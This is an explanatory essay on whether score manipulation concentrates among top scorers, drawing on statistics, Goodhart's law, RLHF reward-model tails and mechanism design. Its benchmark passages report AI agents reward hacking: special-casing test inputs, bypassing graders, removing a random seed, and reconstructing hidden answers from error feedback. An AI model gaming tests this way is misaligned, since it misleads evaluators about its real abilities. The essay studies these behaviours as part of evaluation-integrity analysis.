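# Does manipulation concentrate at the top of a selection process?

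## What does it mean to say that manipulation concentrates at the top?

Selection by score means giving every candidate a number or a rank and choosing on that basis. Universities do this with entrance exams, and public buyers do it with sealed bids. AI developers do it when a model writes many answers to one question and they use a grading program to decide which answer to keep. The score stands in for a quality that is harder to see, so a candidate can also succeed by raising or shaping the score without improving the quality. Manipulation means doing this deliberately. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, describes the general problem but does not specify where among the scores the damage falls.

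People often suspect that manipulation concentrates at the top, meaning among the candidates with the highest scores, including the winner. (In an auction where the lowest bid wins, the top is the lowest bid.) They reason that cheating raises scores and selection takes the highest scores, so it takes the cheats. This is true under some conditions and false under others, and those conditions can be stated exactly.

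Suppose 1,000 people sit an entrance exam for 100 places, and a few of them bought the questions the night before. Whether the best marks are also the most suspect depends on who bought the questions, how much that raised their marks, and whether they risked answering every question correctly.

The pattern can be starker in AI. In *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), seven language models wrote GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. Each model wrote five versions per problem and was scored on the fastest one that passed a correctness test. The benchmark's largest speedup under the standard test, 374 times faster than the usual software, came from GPT-5.5 on an operation called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones as they are. All the test inputs were positive, so the correct output was the same as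 the input. When an input had the exact dimensions used in the test, the model's program returned it unchanged. For any other dimensions, it ran a genuine kernel. Zhang and colleagues exposed this by flipping the sign of the inputs.

Either the model or the person who submits it can be the manipulator. Terminal-Bench is a public set of command-line tasks for AI agents. Its *leaderboard integrity update* reserves "reward hacking" for a model that exploits a loophole and "cheating" for a submitter who alters the benchmark or slips the agent information about the tasks. One submitter, for example, had stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program file. Both reward hacking and cheating are manipulation, because they raise a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure.

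### How scores become choices

A selection rule turns scores into choices, and three rules cover most cases. A pass mark lets through everyone above a fixed score, as in a driving test. A best-k rule gives a fixed number of places to the highest scorers, as with the 100 university places, so the score a candidate needs depends on how the others did. A single-best rule picks only the highest scorer. Most auctions work this way, and so does best-of-n in AI, which means drawing n candidates and keeping the one that scores highest, or the first that succeeds. The kernel benchmark used best-of-5.

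The selection rule affects how much one manipulated candidate can change the outcome. At the university, a cheat who gets in takes one honest applicant's place and leaves the other 99 admissions as they were. Under a single-best rule, the same cheat either changes nothing or takes the only place. The rule also affects how high a cheat wants to score, since scoring far above a pass mark brings no extra benefit and may draw attention.

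### Three claims that come apart

"Manipulation concentrates at the top" can mean any of three things. The share claim is that the higher the score, the larger the fraction of candidates at that score who manipulated it. The aim claim is that those who manipulate are trying to reach the top. The bulk claim is that most candidates who manipulated their scores are at the top. People easily confuse these claims, though each can be true while the other two are false.

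In another version of the leaked exam, the pass mark is 50 and the buyers only want to pass. The stolen answers add 20 marks to each buyer's score, so the handful who would have scored 75 unaided get 95. Only the share claim holds here. A 95 is suspect because hardly anyone gets one honestly, but nobody aimed for it and most of the buyers score in the fifties.

Only the bulk claim holds in a school where 80% of pupils receive the highest grade and 2% of the pupils at every grade copied their homework to save time. 80% of the copying is at the top grade because 80% of the pupils are, so a top grade is no evidence that a pupil copied.

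*SWE-Marathon* (2026) provides a real case for the aim claim. AI agents worked on twenty software projects that would each take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, and an audit of all 1,300 runs found that in 10.2% of them the agent submitted work containing a deliberate bypass of the grader. Those agents were aiming for full marks, but the benchmark's defences caught all 132 bypasses and gave them nothing, so every cheat the audit identified finished at the bottom. Against a weaker grader, some of the same bypasses might well have reached the top, as the ReLU program did until Zhang and colleagues hardened the test.

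### The share claim as arithmetic

Of the three, the share claim is the one that matters to somebody looking at a high score and wondering whether to trust it, and Bayes' rule settles when it holds. Let p be the share of all candidates who manipulated. Let f_M(s) describe how common a score s is among them, and f_H(s) how common it is among honest candidates. Then the manipulated share at score s is

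p · f_M(s) / [ p · f_M(s) + (1 − p) · f_H(s) ]

Dividing the manipulated part by the honest part puts the same fact in terms of odds:

odds of manipulation at s = p / (1 − p) × f_M(s) / f_H(s)

The first factor, the prior odds, is the same at every score. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a given score is among manipulated candidates than among honest ones. Only this ratio varies with s, so the manipulated share rises with the score exactly where the ratio rises. *Remarks on the monotonicity of default probabilities* (Tasche, 2002) derives this result for banks, where the hidden type is whether a borrower will default and the score is a credit rating. It also proves that a single cut-off is the best way to use a score at every tolerated false-alarm rate only if the ratio never changes direction as the score rises.

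Suppose 1% of candidates manipulate their scores, so the prior odds of manipulation are 1 to 99. Honest scores follow N(0,1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and manipulated scores follow N(2,1), the same curve shifted up by two. The likelihood ratio is then e^(2s − 2), so each extra point of score multiplies the odds of manipulation by about 7.4. The share of candidates who manipulated is about 0.14% at a score of 0, 7% at 2, 36% at 3, and 80% at 4.

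The same numbers show how the share claim differs from the bulk claim. A pool of 100,000 has 1,000 manipulated candidates. About 159 of them score above 3, along with about 134 honest candidates, so a little over half of that group is manipulated. The other 841 manipulated candidates, 84% of the total, score lower, among almost all of the honest ones, so removing everyone above 3 would miss them.

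The lecture text *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a general condition under which the pattern in this example holds. If a score is a true value plus independent noise, and the noise has a log-concave density (one whose logarithm never bends upwards, as with the bell curve), then a higher score is always evidence of a higher true value. Economists call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. The result applies to cheating if we treat the size of the illicit boost, which is zero for honest candidates, as the true value and the ordinary spread of honest scores as the noise. So the share claim holds when cheats come from the same pool as everybody else and their boost is unrelated to how well they would have done without it. The boost can differ from one cheat to another.

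That second requirement is the one most likely to fail. People who would have done badly have the most reason to cheat and need to improve their results the most, while a strong candidate may need only a small boost.

### Turning the result around

The 1% and the honest N(0,1) stay the same, but the manipulated scores now follow N(1, 0.5²), with a mean one point above the honest average and half the spread. This happens if cheats aim for a safe, middling score. A candidate worth −2 adds two points to reach 0, one worth 0 adds one point, and one worth 1 adds half a point to reach 1.5. The likelihood ratio is now 2e^(−1.5s² + 4s − 2), which rises until s = 1.33 and then falls rapidly toward zero.

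| Score | Manipulated share if cheats follow N(2, 1) | Manipulated share if cheats follow N(1, 0.5²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14% | 0.27% |
| 1 | 1% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 7% | 2% |
| 3 | 36% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 80% | below 0.001% |

The share of cheaters peaks near 4% at a score of 1.33 and falls to about 0.06% at 3, well below the 1% in the whole population, so a very high score is evidence of honesty. Cheating still raises scores by a full standard deviation on average in this example, but that isn't enough to concentrate cheaters at the top. The one-line argument for suspecting the top relied only on the average, whereas the share at very high scores depends on how quickly the two distributions thin out relative to each other. Tasche sketches a similar pattern for borrowers. If insolvent firms tend to score near 0 and solvent ones far from 0 on either side, a sensible bank rejects firms that score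 in a middle band.

Manipulation can also concentrate at the top if it makes scores more variable without raising their average. If manipulated scores follow N(0, 2²), with the same mean as honest scores but twice the standard deviation, the manipulated share is 0.5% at score 0, about 13% at 3, and 67% at both 4 and −4. In the stress tests for *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack removed a fixed random seed after recognising that more variable results gave it a better chance of a lucky one. Its 311 submissions averaged 484, but a rule that keeps only the best submission would give it a score of 1,501.

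Whether manipulation concentrates at the top therefore depends on the likelihood ratio. To know the shape of that ratio, we have to know how the particular kind of manipulation changes scores, and whose scores it changes, because selecting by score doesn't determine the shape.

### Many draws, one winner

Best-of-n adds a second ingredient, the number of tries. If each draw has probability p of being manipulated, and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of n is manipulated is

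1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is 1%, this probability is about 5% for five draws, 63% for a hundred and over 99% for five hundred. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise says that whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit in AI output depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. Best-of-n only picks among outputs the model produces, so if p is zero, it can't find the exploit however large n is.

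The formula gives the chance that a manipulated candidate is in the pool. Whether it wins is up to the likelihood ratio again. With five draws from the first example, where cheats follow N(2,1), the winner is manipulated just under 4% of the time, against 1% for a single draw. With 100,000 draws it is manipulated well over nine times in ten. In the example with middling cheats, five draws also raise the figure, to between 2 and 3%, because the best of five is usually only a fairly good score. At 100,000 draws the winner is practically never a cheat. More selection first helps these cheats and then shuts them out. (It also favours ordinary overestimates, which need no cheat at all: *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the top score going more and more often to a candidate whose score is too optimistic as the number of candidates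 grows.)

Independence is a strong assumption, and when it fails, the formula can predict too much manipulation or too little. Suppose p averages 1% over many tasks, but only because 2% of the tasks have a loophole that the model takes half the time. A hundred draws per task will then turn up manipulation on about 2% of tasks, whereas the formula with p = 1% predicts 63%. The formula can predict too little when an agent learns between attempts. In another *EdgeBench* stress test, which involved predicting the flow behind a cylinder, the agent treated the errors it got back as equations and reconstructed the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. The result was a lookup table that no single blind draw would have produced. It scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission with actual physics in it scored 0.165.

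*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where more candidates did not bring more manipulation. At every step of a task, the agents drew four or eight independent proposals, and a second model chose which to carry out. Among attempts that passed, 0.9% were reward hacks without this selection and 0.7% with it, and the number did not grow between four proposals and eight. This is probably largely because the second model could not see the final score and chose by reading the proposals and judging which made real progress. In one case, however, its choices at successive steps led to the benchmark's published solution.

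### What would count as evidence

Testing the share claim means comparing the manipulated share at different scores. This requires checking authenticity at every score level, using a method that does not depend on the score. Few published checks meet both requirements.

Audits usually leave out the low-scoring attempts. Bhandari and colleagues had a judge model examine all 2,300 passing attempts, reasonably excluding failed ones because they earn no reward, and it found 17 hacks. Terminal-Bench likewise announced a judge for passing trials only. Zhang and colleagues, after correcting their benchmark, audited the 453 kernels that still beat the standard software and confirmed four hacks. Both hack rates are under 1%, which is fairly clean. They cannot show whether the share of hacks rises with the score, because nobody checked the low-scoring attempts, and an audit of only the top can find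 manipulation only there.

*SWE-Marathon* did audit every run, but its audit detects only exploits that leave traces in the record or set off the grader's tripwires, which also help keep cheats from scoring. An exploit good enough to escape notice would have kept its reward and been recorded as honest work. The paper therefore treats its rates as lower bounds, and the missing cases are disproportionately ones that would have been at the top.

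*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the right design. Fourteen models made 2,912 attempts at long engineering tasks with no pass mark. Reviewer models read every attempt, whatever its score, and searched the commands for signs that the agent was pursuing points without doing the work. People checked each finding that counted. The review found 38 attempts with an exploit, 1.3% of the total, and 30 of those had already scored zero. Restoring the scores of the other eight would not have changed any model's rank. Most of the manipulation on this benchmark was therefore at the bottom. The grader ran in isolation on its own copy of the checking code and used hidden cases, so the result applies to well-defended scores, and an easily fooled grader could produce the opposite result.

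Repeating the exercise elsewhere requires records that outsiders can re-examine. NIST, the US standards agency, points to the coding benchmark SWE-bench, whose public logs let people reassess the leaderboard after a loophole was discovered. The reviewers should not see the scores, and their error rate matters a great deal where cheating is rare. In the first example, reviewers who wrongly flagged one honest candidate in a hundred would report about 1.1% manipulation at score 0, where the true rate is 0.14%. The sample has to be drawn band by band and include most or all of the top band, because only about 290 of the 100,000 candidates in that example score above 3, and a random sample of a thousand would contain roughly three of them.

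## When does picking the highest score mean picking the largest error?

High scores overstate quality even when nobody cheats. To see why, split each score into two parts:

M = G + ξ

M is the measure, or score, and G is the goal, the quality the selector wants. The difference between them is ξ (xi), which might come from luck on the day, a lenient marker or a paid-for boost. A candidate can reach the top through a high G or a high ξ, and most get there with some of each. The candidates at the top therefore have better luck than average, even if luck averages zero over the whole pool.

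Suppose the 1,000 exam candidates from before are all honest. Their quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and their luck follows an independent one with standard deviation 0.5. On average, the best score is about 3.6, made up of 2.9 points of quality and 0.7 of luck. If the winner sits another exam with fresh luck, their expected score is 2.9. Statisticians call this drop regression to the mean.

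Its counterpart in auctions is the winner's curse. When several companies bid for the same oil field based on their estimates of its value, the winner tends to be whoever overestimated most, and a company that doesn't allow for this will overpay. The oil field is worth the same to everyone, so G doesn't vary and the highest bid has the largest error. In the exam, the winner usually isn't the luckiest candidate. The luckiest of the 1,000 has about 1.6 points of luck, more than twice what the winner has.

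A disappointing winner is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. An investigator would have to show that winners fall short by more than honest luck predicts. For bell curves, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula for that prediction. If a is the variance of G, b the smaller variance of ξ, and c their covariance, then the average quality of candidates who score above a high bar m is roughly

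m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

In the exam that is 0.8m. If good candidates tend to be lucky, with c = 0.25, the fraction falls to 0.71. If they tend to be unlucky, with c = −0.25, it rises to 1 and the top scores contain no inflation.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail as a target. Regressional Goodhart is the effect just described, where selecting for the score also selects for luck. Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. People who log more hours usually get more done, but someone who logs 120 hours a week probably isn't working for all of them. Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the measure in a way that does nothing for the goal. Children with many books at home may do well at school, but delivering books to every home won't necessarily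 improve anyone's marks. Adversarial Goodhart happens when another party knows what the measure is and works to score well on it for their own ends. Only this last kind is manipulation, and the other three can produce a bad winner even when nobody is gaming the measure.

### How the tail of the error matters

The exam winner's luck was modest because very large errors are rare under a bell curve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out what happens under other distributions. They keep the top fraction α of candidates by score and study how well M and G still correlate among those candidates as α shrinks. Except in one worst case, they assume that ξ is independent of G. They measure the error by ε, the standard deviation of ξ divided by that of G, so the correlation in the whole pool is 1/√(1 + ε²). In the exam, ε is 0.5 and the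 correlation is 0.89.

If both G and ξ follow bell curves, the correlation among the top fraction α is, for small α, roughly

1 / ( ε √(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π) )

This goes to zero, but only as fast as the square root of a logarithm grows. An exact calculation for the exam gives 0.64 among the top 10%, 0.53 among the top 1% and 0.35 among the top one in a million. The score gets worse at ranking the finalists, but their average quality rises from 1.6 to 2.4 to 4.4 over the same three groups. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a benign Goodhart effect.

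The benefit of stricter selection levels off if the goal has a maximum and the error is exponential. El-Mhamdi and Hoang let G vary evenly between 0 and 1, so nobody can clear a bar above 1 on quality alone. Raising the bar further cuts every candidate's chance of clearing it by the same proportion, because the tail of an exponential distribution shrinks at a constant rate. The mix of candidates above the bar then stops changing. If the average error is 0.1, for instance, the average quality of those selected reaches 0.9 when the selector keeps the top 10%, and it stays there as selection gets stricter.

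With a power-law error, raising the bar eventually lowers the average quality of those selected. A power law has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve or an exponential. If the density of the error ξ falls off as x^(−β), a candidate of quality g clears a high bar m with a probability proportional to 1/(m − g)^(β − 1). If β is 3.5, the best possible candidate is 5.7 times as likely as the worst to clear a bar of 2, but only 1.27 times as likely to clear a bar of 11 and 1.03 times as likely to clear a bar of 101. As the bar rises, average quality among those selected first rises, then falls back to the average of the whole pool, which is no better than selecting at random. The correlation between quality and score among those selected also turns negative. Weaker candidates need larger errors to clear the bar, and the larger the error needed, the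 further power-law errors tend to overshoot it, so the weakest candidates who get through tend to have the highest scores.

From this, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb that the selected fraction should be no smaller than ε. By their figures, the smallest fraction to select is about the top 49% when the correlation between score and quality is 0.9, and about the top 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Filling the 100 university places from 1,000 applicants would require 0.995, which is higher than anyone should expect from an exam.

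But the rule is much too strict for many cases, because it suits a heavy-tailed error and a goal with a maximum. If the error follows a bell curve, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the score stays useful until α is around exp(−1/(2ε²)), which is 12% at a correlation of 0.9 and about one in 50 billion at 0.99. The result also changes if the goal has a power-law tail. If that tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation at the very top approaches 1. If it is lighter, selection eventually does harm, but in their example the harm began at about the top one in four million, while the rule's cutoff would have been one in 256.

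### Reward models and the KL penalty

AI developers face this problem when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model on human preferences to score answers, then train the language model to earn high scores. The scores contain errors, so developers usually subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the base model it started as. KL divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is than the base model to produce each output. Developers hope that a model that stays close to its base will keep producing outputs that the reward model scores accurately.

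Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail. Their main theorem is that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first.

The proof works by making rare, extreme outcomes slightly more likely. Suppose the base model earns a reward above t with probability 1/t³. Now let the new model earn rewards above 1,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. If it instead earns rewards above a million one time in 100,000, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence falls to 0.0003. The KL penalty almost disappears because it depends only on probabilities, not on the size of the rewards. With an exponential tail, rewards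 above a million are so improbable under the base model that the divergence is about 10 in both cases.

Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models. They show that if true quality is light-tailed, a model of this kind can earn unlimited reward while its answers are no better than the base model's. They get the same result without a KL penalty by keeping only outputs that score above a rising threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average quality returns to its level before selection. If the error is still independent but its tail is lighter than any exponential, average quality rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

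"Catastrophic" is a strong word for ending up no better than at the start. The theorem shows only that these models exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, the reward and the divergence will more likely grow together, which could leave room for real improvement. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. A model that sometimes exploits the reward can then gain most by making those exploits more extreme and letting its other answers get worse, which would concentrate the manipulation in a few outputs with enormous scores.

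Penalizing Rényi divergence of order above 1 instead of KL can close the loophole. This divergence averages a power of the probability ratio, while KL averages its logarithm, so it heavily penalizes making a very rare event much more common. In the example above, the order-2 version rises from about 11.5 to 18.4 as the model switches to the rarer, larger rewards. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting this divergence keeps the average reward finite for a family of heavy tails somewhat lighter than power laws. In the paper's experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties also kept the reward closer to true quality than KL did.

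This matters in practice only if real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for the Llama texts both looked close to a bell curve. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

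They also used an optimiser to search for strings that Starling would overrate. It found some, but Llama was so unlikely to write them that producing the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is decent evidence of light tails in those two models. It is weaker evidence about the much larger reward models in use now, and no search can cover the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

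A reward with a fixed maximum can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. For such rewards, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) looks at how densely the scores of a model's answers cluster near the maximum, and it allows that density to vary by prompt. A reward model might therefore look safe on average but still fail on some prompts.

### When the error depends on quality

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that when a language model optimises hard against a reward model, true quality eventually falls. That shouldn't happen if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, although they can't rule out that Gao's reward models had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

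Independence is a strong assumption, because it requires a grader's errors to follow the same distribution for excellent answers as for terrible ones. Kwa and colleagues show how easily the reassuring result can fail without it. In their example, quality follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Candidates within one point of average get an error with mean zero and standard deviation 2, and everyone else gets a perfectly accurate score. All the errors are light-tailed and unbiased. Yet among candidates who score 6, mediocre ones with large errors outnumber those whose quality is 6 by about 300,000 to one. However high the bar goes, the average quality of those above it never gets past 1, the top of the mediocre range. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but it is 1, because the better of the mediocre candidates need smaller errors to clear a high bar.) If everyone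 had the same error distribution as the mediocre candidates, selecting harder would keep raising average quality, so selection fails here because the best candidates are scored more accurately.

Something similar can happen in best-of-n. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the scores of right and wrong answers as two bell curves. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first improves with n and later declines. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

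n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, that is about 7 answers. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is about 3,000. A developer who tested best-of-n at 100 answers could see steady improvement in the second case and have no warning of the decline.

When errors depend on quality, selection can also push average quality below its starting point, which never happens in the limit with independent errors. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heavier for worse candidates. As the selector becomes stricter, the average quality of those selected falls without limit. In another case, studied by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors go with low quality, and a lighter tail makes quality fall faster. So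 checking how heavy the tail is can give the wrong answer without also checking which candidates have the large errors.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimisation backfires, without assuming independence. They trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, on rewards that differed from the true one by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, true reward rose at first and then fell as the agents optimised harder. Rewards in these worlds are bounded, so heavy tails can't be the cause. Under enough optimisation pressure, an agent can switch abruptly to a strategy that scores higher on the flawed reward but lower on the true one.

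### When selected evidence is better evidence

Selection by an interested party can even help the person judging. In the French *agrégation*, a competitive exam for teaching posts, candidates draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) shows that the examiner may learn more this way than from a subject chosen at random.

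In their model, a performance is ability plus noise. The examiner sees either one random performance or the best of k, picked by the candidate. An examiner who knows k can correct for the average inflation by subtracting it. The remaining error depends on how widely the noise in the best performance varies. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The noise in the best of ten performances averages 1.54, but its standard deviation is only 0.59, so the best performance is a more precise guide to ability than a random one. If the noise is exponential instead, picking the best of ten raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.24, and the examiner learns less.

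Di Tillio and colleagues give the exact condition for when more draws help. Let F(x) be the probability that the noise is at most x. More draws always help if −log F is log-concave, as with bell-curve and logistic noise, and always hurt if it is log-convex, as with exponential noise. Extra draws make no difference only when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution. The same result applies to auctions. When bidders' private estimates contain exponential noise, each additional bidder makes the winning bid a worse guide to the item's value.

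The examiner's knowledge matters as much as the noise. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2018 draft of *Strategic Sample Selection* covers examiners who are unsure of k, or who don't realise that the candidate chose which performance to show. Uncertainty about k always hurts the examiner under Gumbel noise. With bell-curve noise and an even chance that k is 1 or 2, an examiner still often does better than with a random draw, especially if they were inclined to fail the candidate. With bell-curve noise, even an examiner who doesn't realise that the candidate chose can gain, if they are strongly inclined to fail people. If the noise is symmetric and such an examiner starts out indifferent between passing and failing, the candidate's choice of the better of two performances adds exactly as many wrong passes as it prevents wrong failures.

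This doesn't contradict the results on heavy tails, because Di Tillio and colleagues study several draws from one candidate of fixed ability, whereas El-Mhamdi and Hoang compare many candidates of different quality. The candidate in the exam also chooses among genuine performances and can't forge a better one, so the examiner knows what distribution the chosen performance came from. Someone who buys the questions changes that distribution, and the examiner can't reliably estimate how much to subtract from the score.

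### What a manipulator changes

In the model, a manipulator adds to ξ, and a few manipulators can give ξ a heavy tail that it lacks when everyone is honest. Suppose 1% of the exam candidates, chosen regardless of ability, add a boost that exceeds b points with probability 1/b³, for any b of at least 1. Most of these boosts are below 1.3, but a few are huge. Over the whole pool, the correlation between score and quality falls only from 0.894 to 0.884, so an examiner who validated the exam on a random sample would probably notice nothing. But 97% of candidates scoring above 5 are now manipulators. The average quality of all candidates above that score is a little under 1, compared with 4.2 when everyone was honest.

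Majka and El-Mhamdi note that their analysis leaves out malicious players, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open whether an attacker could plant data to make the tail of ξ heavier. The arithmetic shows why an attacker might want to, and that the damage depends much more on the size of the largest boosts than on the number of cheats.

Suppose instead that the same 1% each add exactly one point. The tail of ξ stays light. Cheats still become more common as scores rise, as in the Bayes calculation for shifted bell curves, and they make up 27% of candidates who score exactly 5. Cheats with that score have an average quality of 3.2, compared with 4.0 for honest candidates, and the gap is 0.8 at every score. At the very top, nearly all candidates would therefore be very good, even though nearly all would be cheats.

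## Does a cheat aim for the top, or for just enough to pass?

The damage depends on the size of the largest boosts, and cheats partly choose how large a boost to take. They can weigh what extra marks would gain them against what the marks would cost. Let V be the value of being selected and P(s) the chance of selection at score s. Adding x marks takes effort or money c(x), carries a chance d(x) of getting caught, and brings a penalty F if that happens. A candidate whose honest score is s gains from cheating when

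V × [P(s + x) − P(s)] > c(x) + d(x) × F

The selection rule determines P. With a pass mark, P jumps from 0 to 1 at one score and is flat elsewhere, so only the point that reaches the pass mark has any value. With a single prize, P keeps rising as long as some rival might still score higher.

Suppose selection is worth 100 to a candidate. Each mark added by cheating takes effort equivalent to 1 and raises the chance of a penalty of 300 by one percentage point, so it reduces the candidate's expected gain by 4. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the candidate needs fewer than 25 extra marks to pass. If the pass mark is 50, candidates with honest scores from 26 to 49 gain most by cheating up to exactly 50, and the rest have no reason to cheat. If there are 10 candidates at every honest score from 0 to 99, and two in every ten are willing to cheat, 48 cheats join the 10 people who scored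 50 honestly. About 83% of the scores of exactly 50 are manipulated, and no higher scores are.

Suppose the costs stay the same but there is only one prize, and the best rival's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 90 and 100. Each extra mark in that range raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points, which is worth 10 and costs 4, so anyone who cheats at all goes to 100. A candidate at 80 pays 80 for a certain win, and one at 95 pays 20 to raise the chance of winning from 50% to 100%. Cheating isn't worthwhile for candidates below 75. The single prize moves the manipulated scores to the top. It also changes who cheats, because strong candidates had no reason to cheat when they only needed to pass.

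### Faking a score to get over a line

These examples hold the selection rule fixed, but a selector who expects cheating can change it. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) models a regulator who approves or rejects applicants based on a test that the applicants can secretly falsify. One example is a carmaker whose software lowers emissions only during testing. Faking costs more the further the faked result is from the truth, and the applicant cares only about approval.

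If the regulator sets the pass mark at the real standard, applicants who fall just short will fake their way up to it. Perez-Richet and Skreta would instead set the pass mark above the real standard, by the largest amount that is worth faking. In the exam, if anyone worth 50 or more deserves to pass, the pass mark should be 75. A candidate worth less than 50 would have to fake more than 25 marks, which isn't worth doing even to pass. Candidates worth between 50 and 75 would fail if they were honest, so they cheat up to 75. The manipulated scores still cluster at the pass mark, but they all belong to people who deserve to pass. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and prove that the best test in their model always involves it.

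When faking is easier, the best test guarantees a pass only at 100, the top of the scale. At 1.6 per mark, a candidate worth 49 could fake a score of 100 for less than passing is worth. The test therefore gives lower scores a chance of passing that is just high enough to make cheating pointless for the unqualified. A candidate worth 49 passes about 18% of the time without cheating. Everyone worth between 50 and 99 cheats up to 100, so manipulation concentrates at the top score, but everyone who gets that score is qualified. If faking is easier still and the average applicant isn't worth approving, the regulator also has to reject some applicants who score 100.

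This depends on everyone facing the same known cost. If a candidate who deserves 40 marks can buy more at 2 each, reaching 75 costs 70. That candidate passes, while an honest one who deserves 70 may not.

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, look for rules that give nobody a reason to cheat when goods such as school places and public housing are allocated by score instead of price. Under such a rule, the chance of getting a place can rise between any two scores by no more than the cost of faking the difference, divided by the value of a place. A sharp cutoff breaks this condition. If each faked mark costs 4 and a place is worth 100, the chance can rise by at most four percentage points per mark, for instance from zero at a score of 37.5 to 100% at 62.5.

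The cluster at the line disappears, but the selector makes some mistakes. A candidate worth 45 gets a place 30% of the time, and one worth 55 is rejected 30% of the time. In one numerical example with different costs, candidates as a group are 144% better off than under the rule that selects best while tolerating cheating, and the selector loses 6.25% of the value of selection. When places are limited, the same kind of rule applies, but each score gives a lower chance of a place.

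Graded rules stop working if small fakes carry almost no expected penalty. When the chance of detection and the fine both start at zero and grow in proportion to the exaggeration, the expected penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration. The penalty for a tiny exaggeration is then close to zero, so the only rule that gives no reason to exaggerate is one that ignores the score. By the same formula, a minimum fine for even the smallest fake lets the selector make some use of the score again.

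### Gambling for one of a few places

Faking is reliable in those models, but in Lagziel and Lehrer's *The Rise of Manipulation in Stiff Competitions* (2018) it may well backfire. Each player has a private value and can either submit it unchanged or add noise, which raises it by a fixed amount with some probability and otherwise lowers it by the same amount. The k highest results win. Manipulating may reduce a winner's prize but never to zero, and losers face no penalty for it. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that with enough players, everyone manipulates in equilibrium, even if the noise lowers scores on average.

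A small example shows how this happens. Values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and there is one prize. Manipulating adds 10 points one time in ten and subtracts 10 otherwise, and a manipulator who wins keeps only half the prize. Against two honest rivals, a player at 80 expects 64% of the prize by staying honest and 26% by manipulating. Against 30 honest rivals, the figures are 0.12% and 0.21%, so manipulating is worthwhile. A player at 95 still does better honestly against 30 rivals, but not against 60. A player at 100 would beat any number of honest rivals, and has a reason to manipulate only if rivals might end up above 100 by manipulating.

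Manipulation therefore starts among weak players and spreads upward as competition grows. While it is spreading, the highest scores can stay free of manipulation, because a 10-point boost can't lift weaker players past the strongest honest ones. Once everyone manipulates, a high score is no more suspect than a low one.

Cutting the number of places or admitting more competitors makes manipulation more attractive here, because a player who was going to lose anyway risks nothing. Lagziel and Lehrer's result still holds if losers face a small chance of punishment, as long as that chance shrinks as the field grows. A fixed chance could change the outcome. The player at 80 with 30 rivals does better by being honest if manipulation carries an expected penalty of one thousandth of the prize, win or lose. Lagziel and Lehrer argue that such penalties are hard to maintain in practice, since people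 design their manipulations after seeing the rules.

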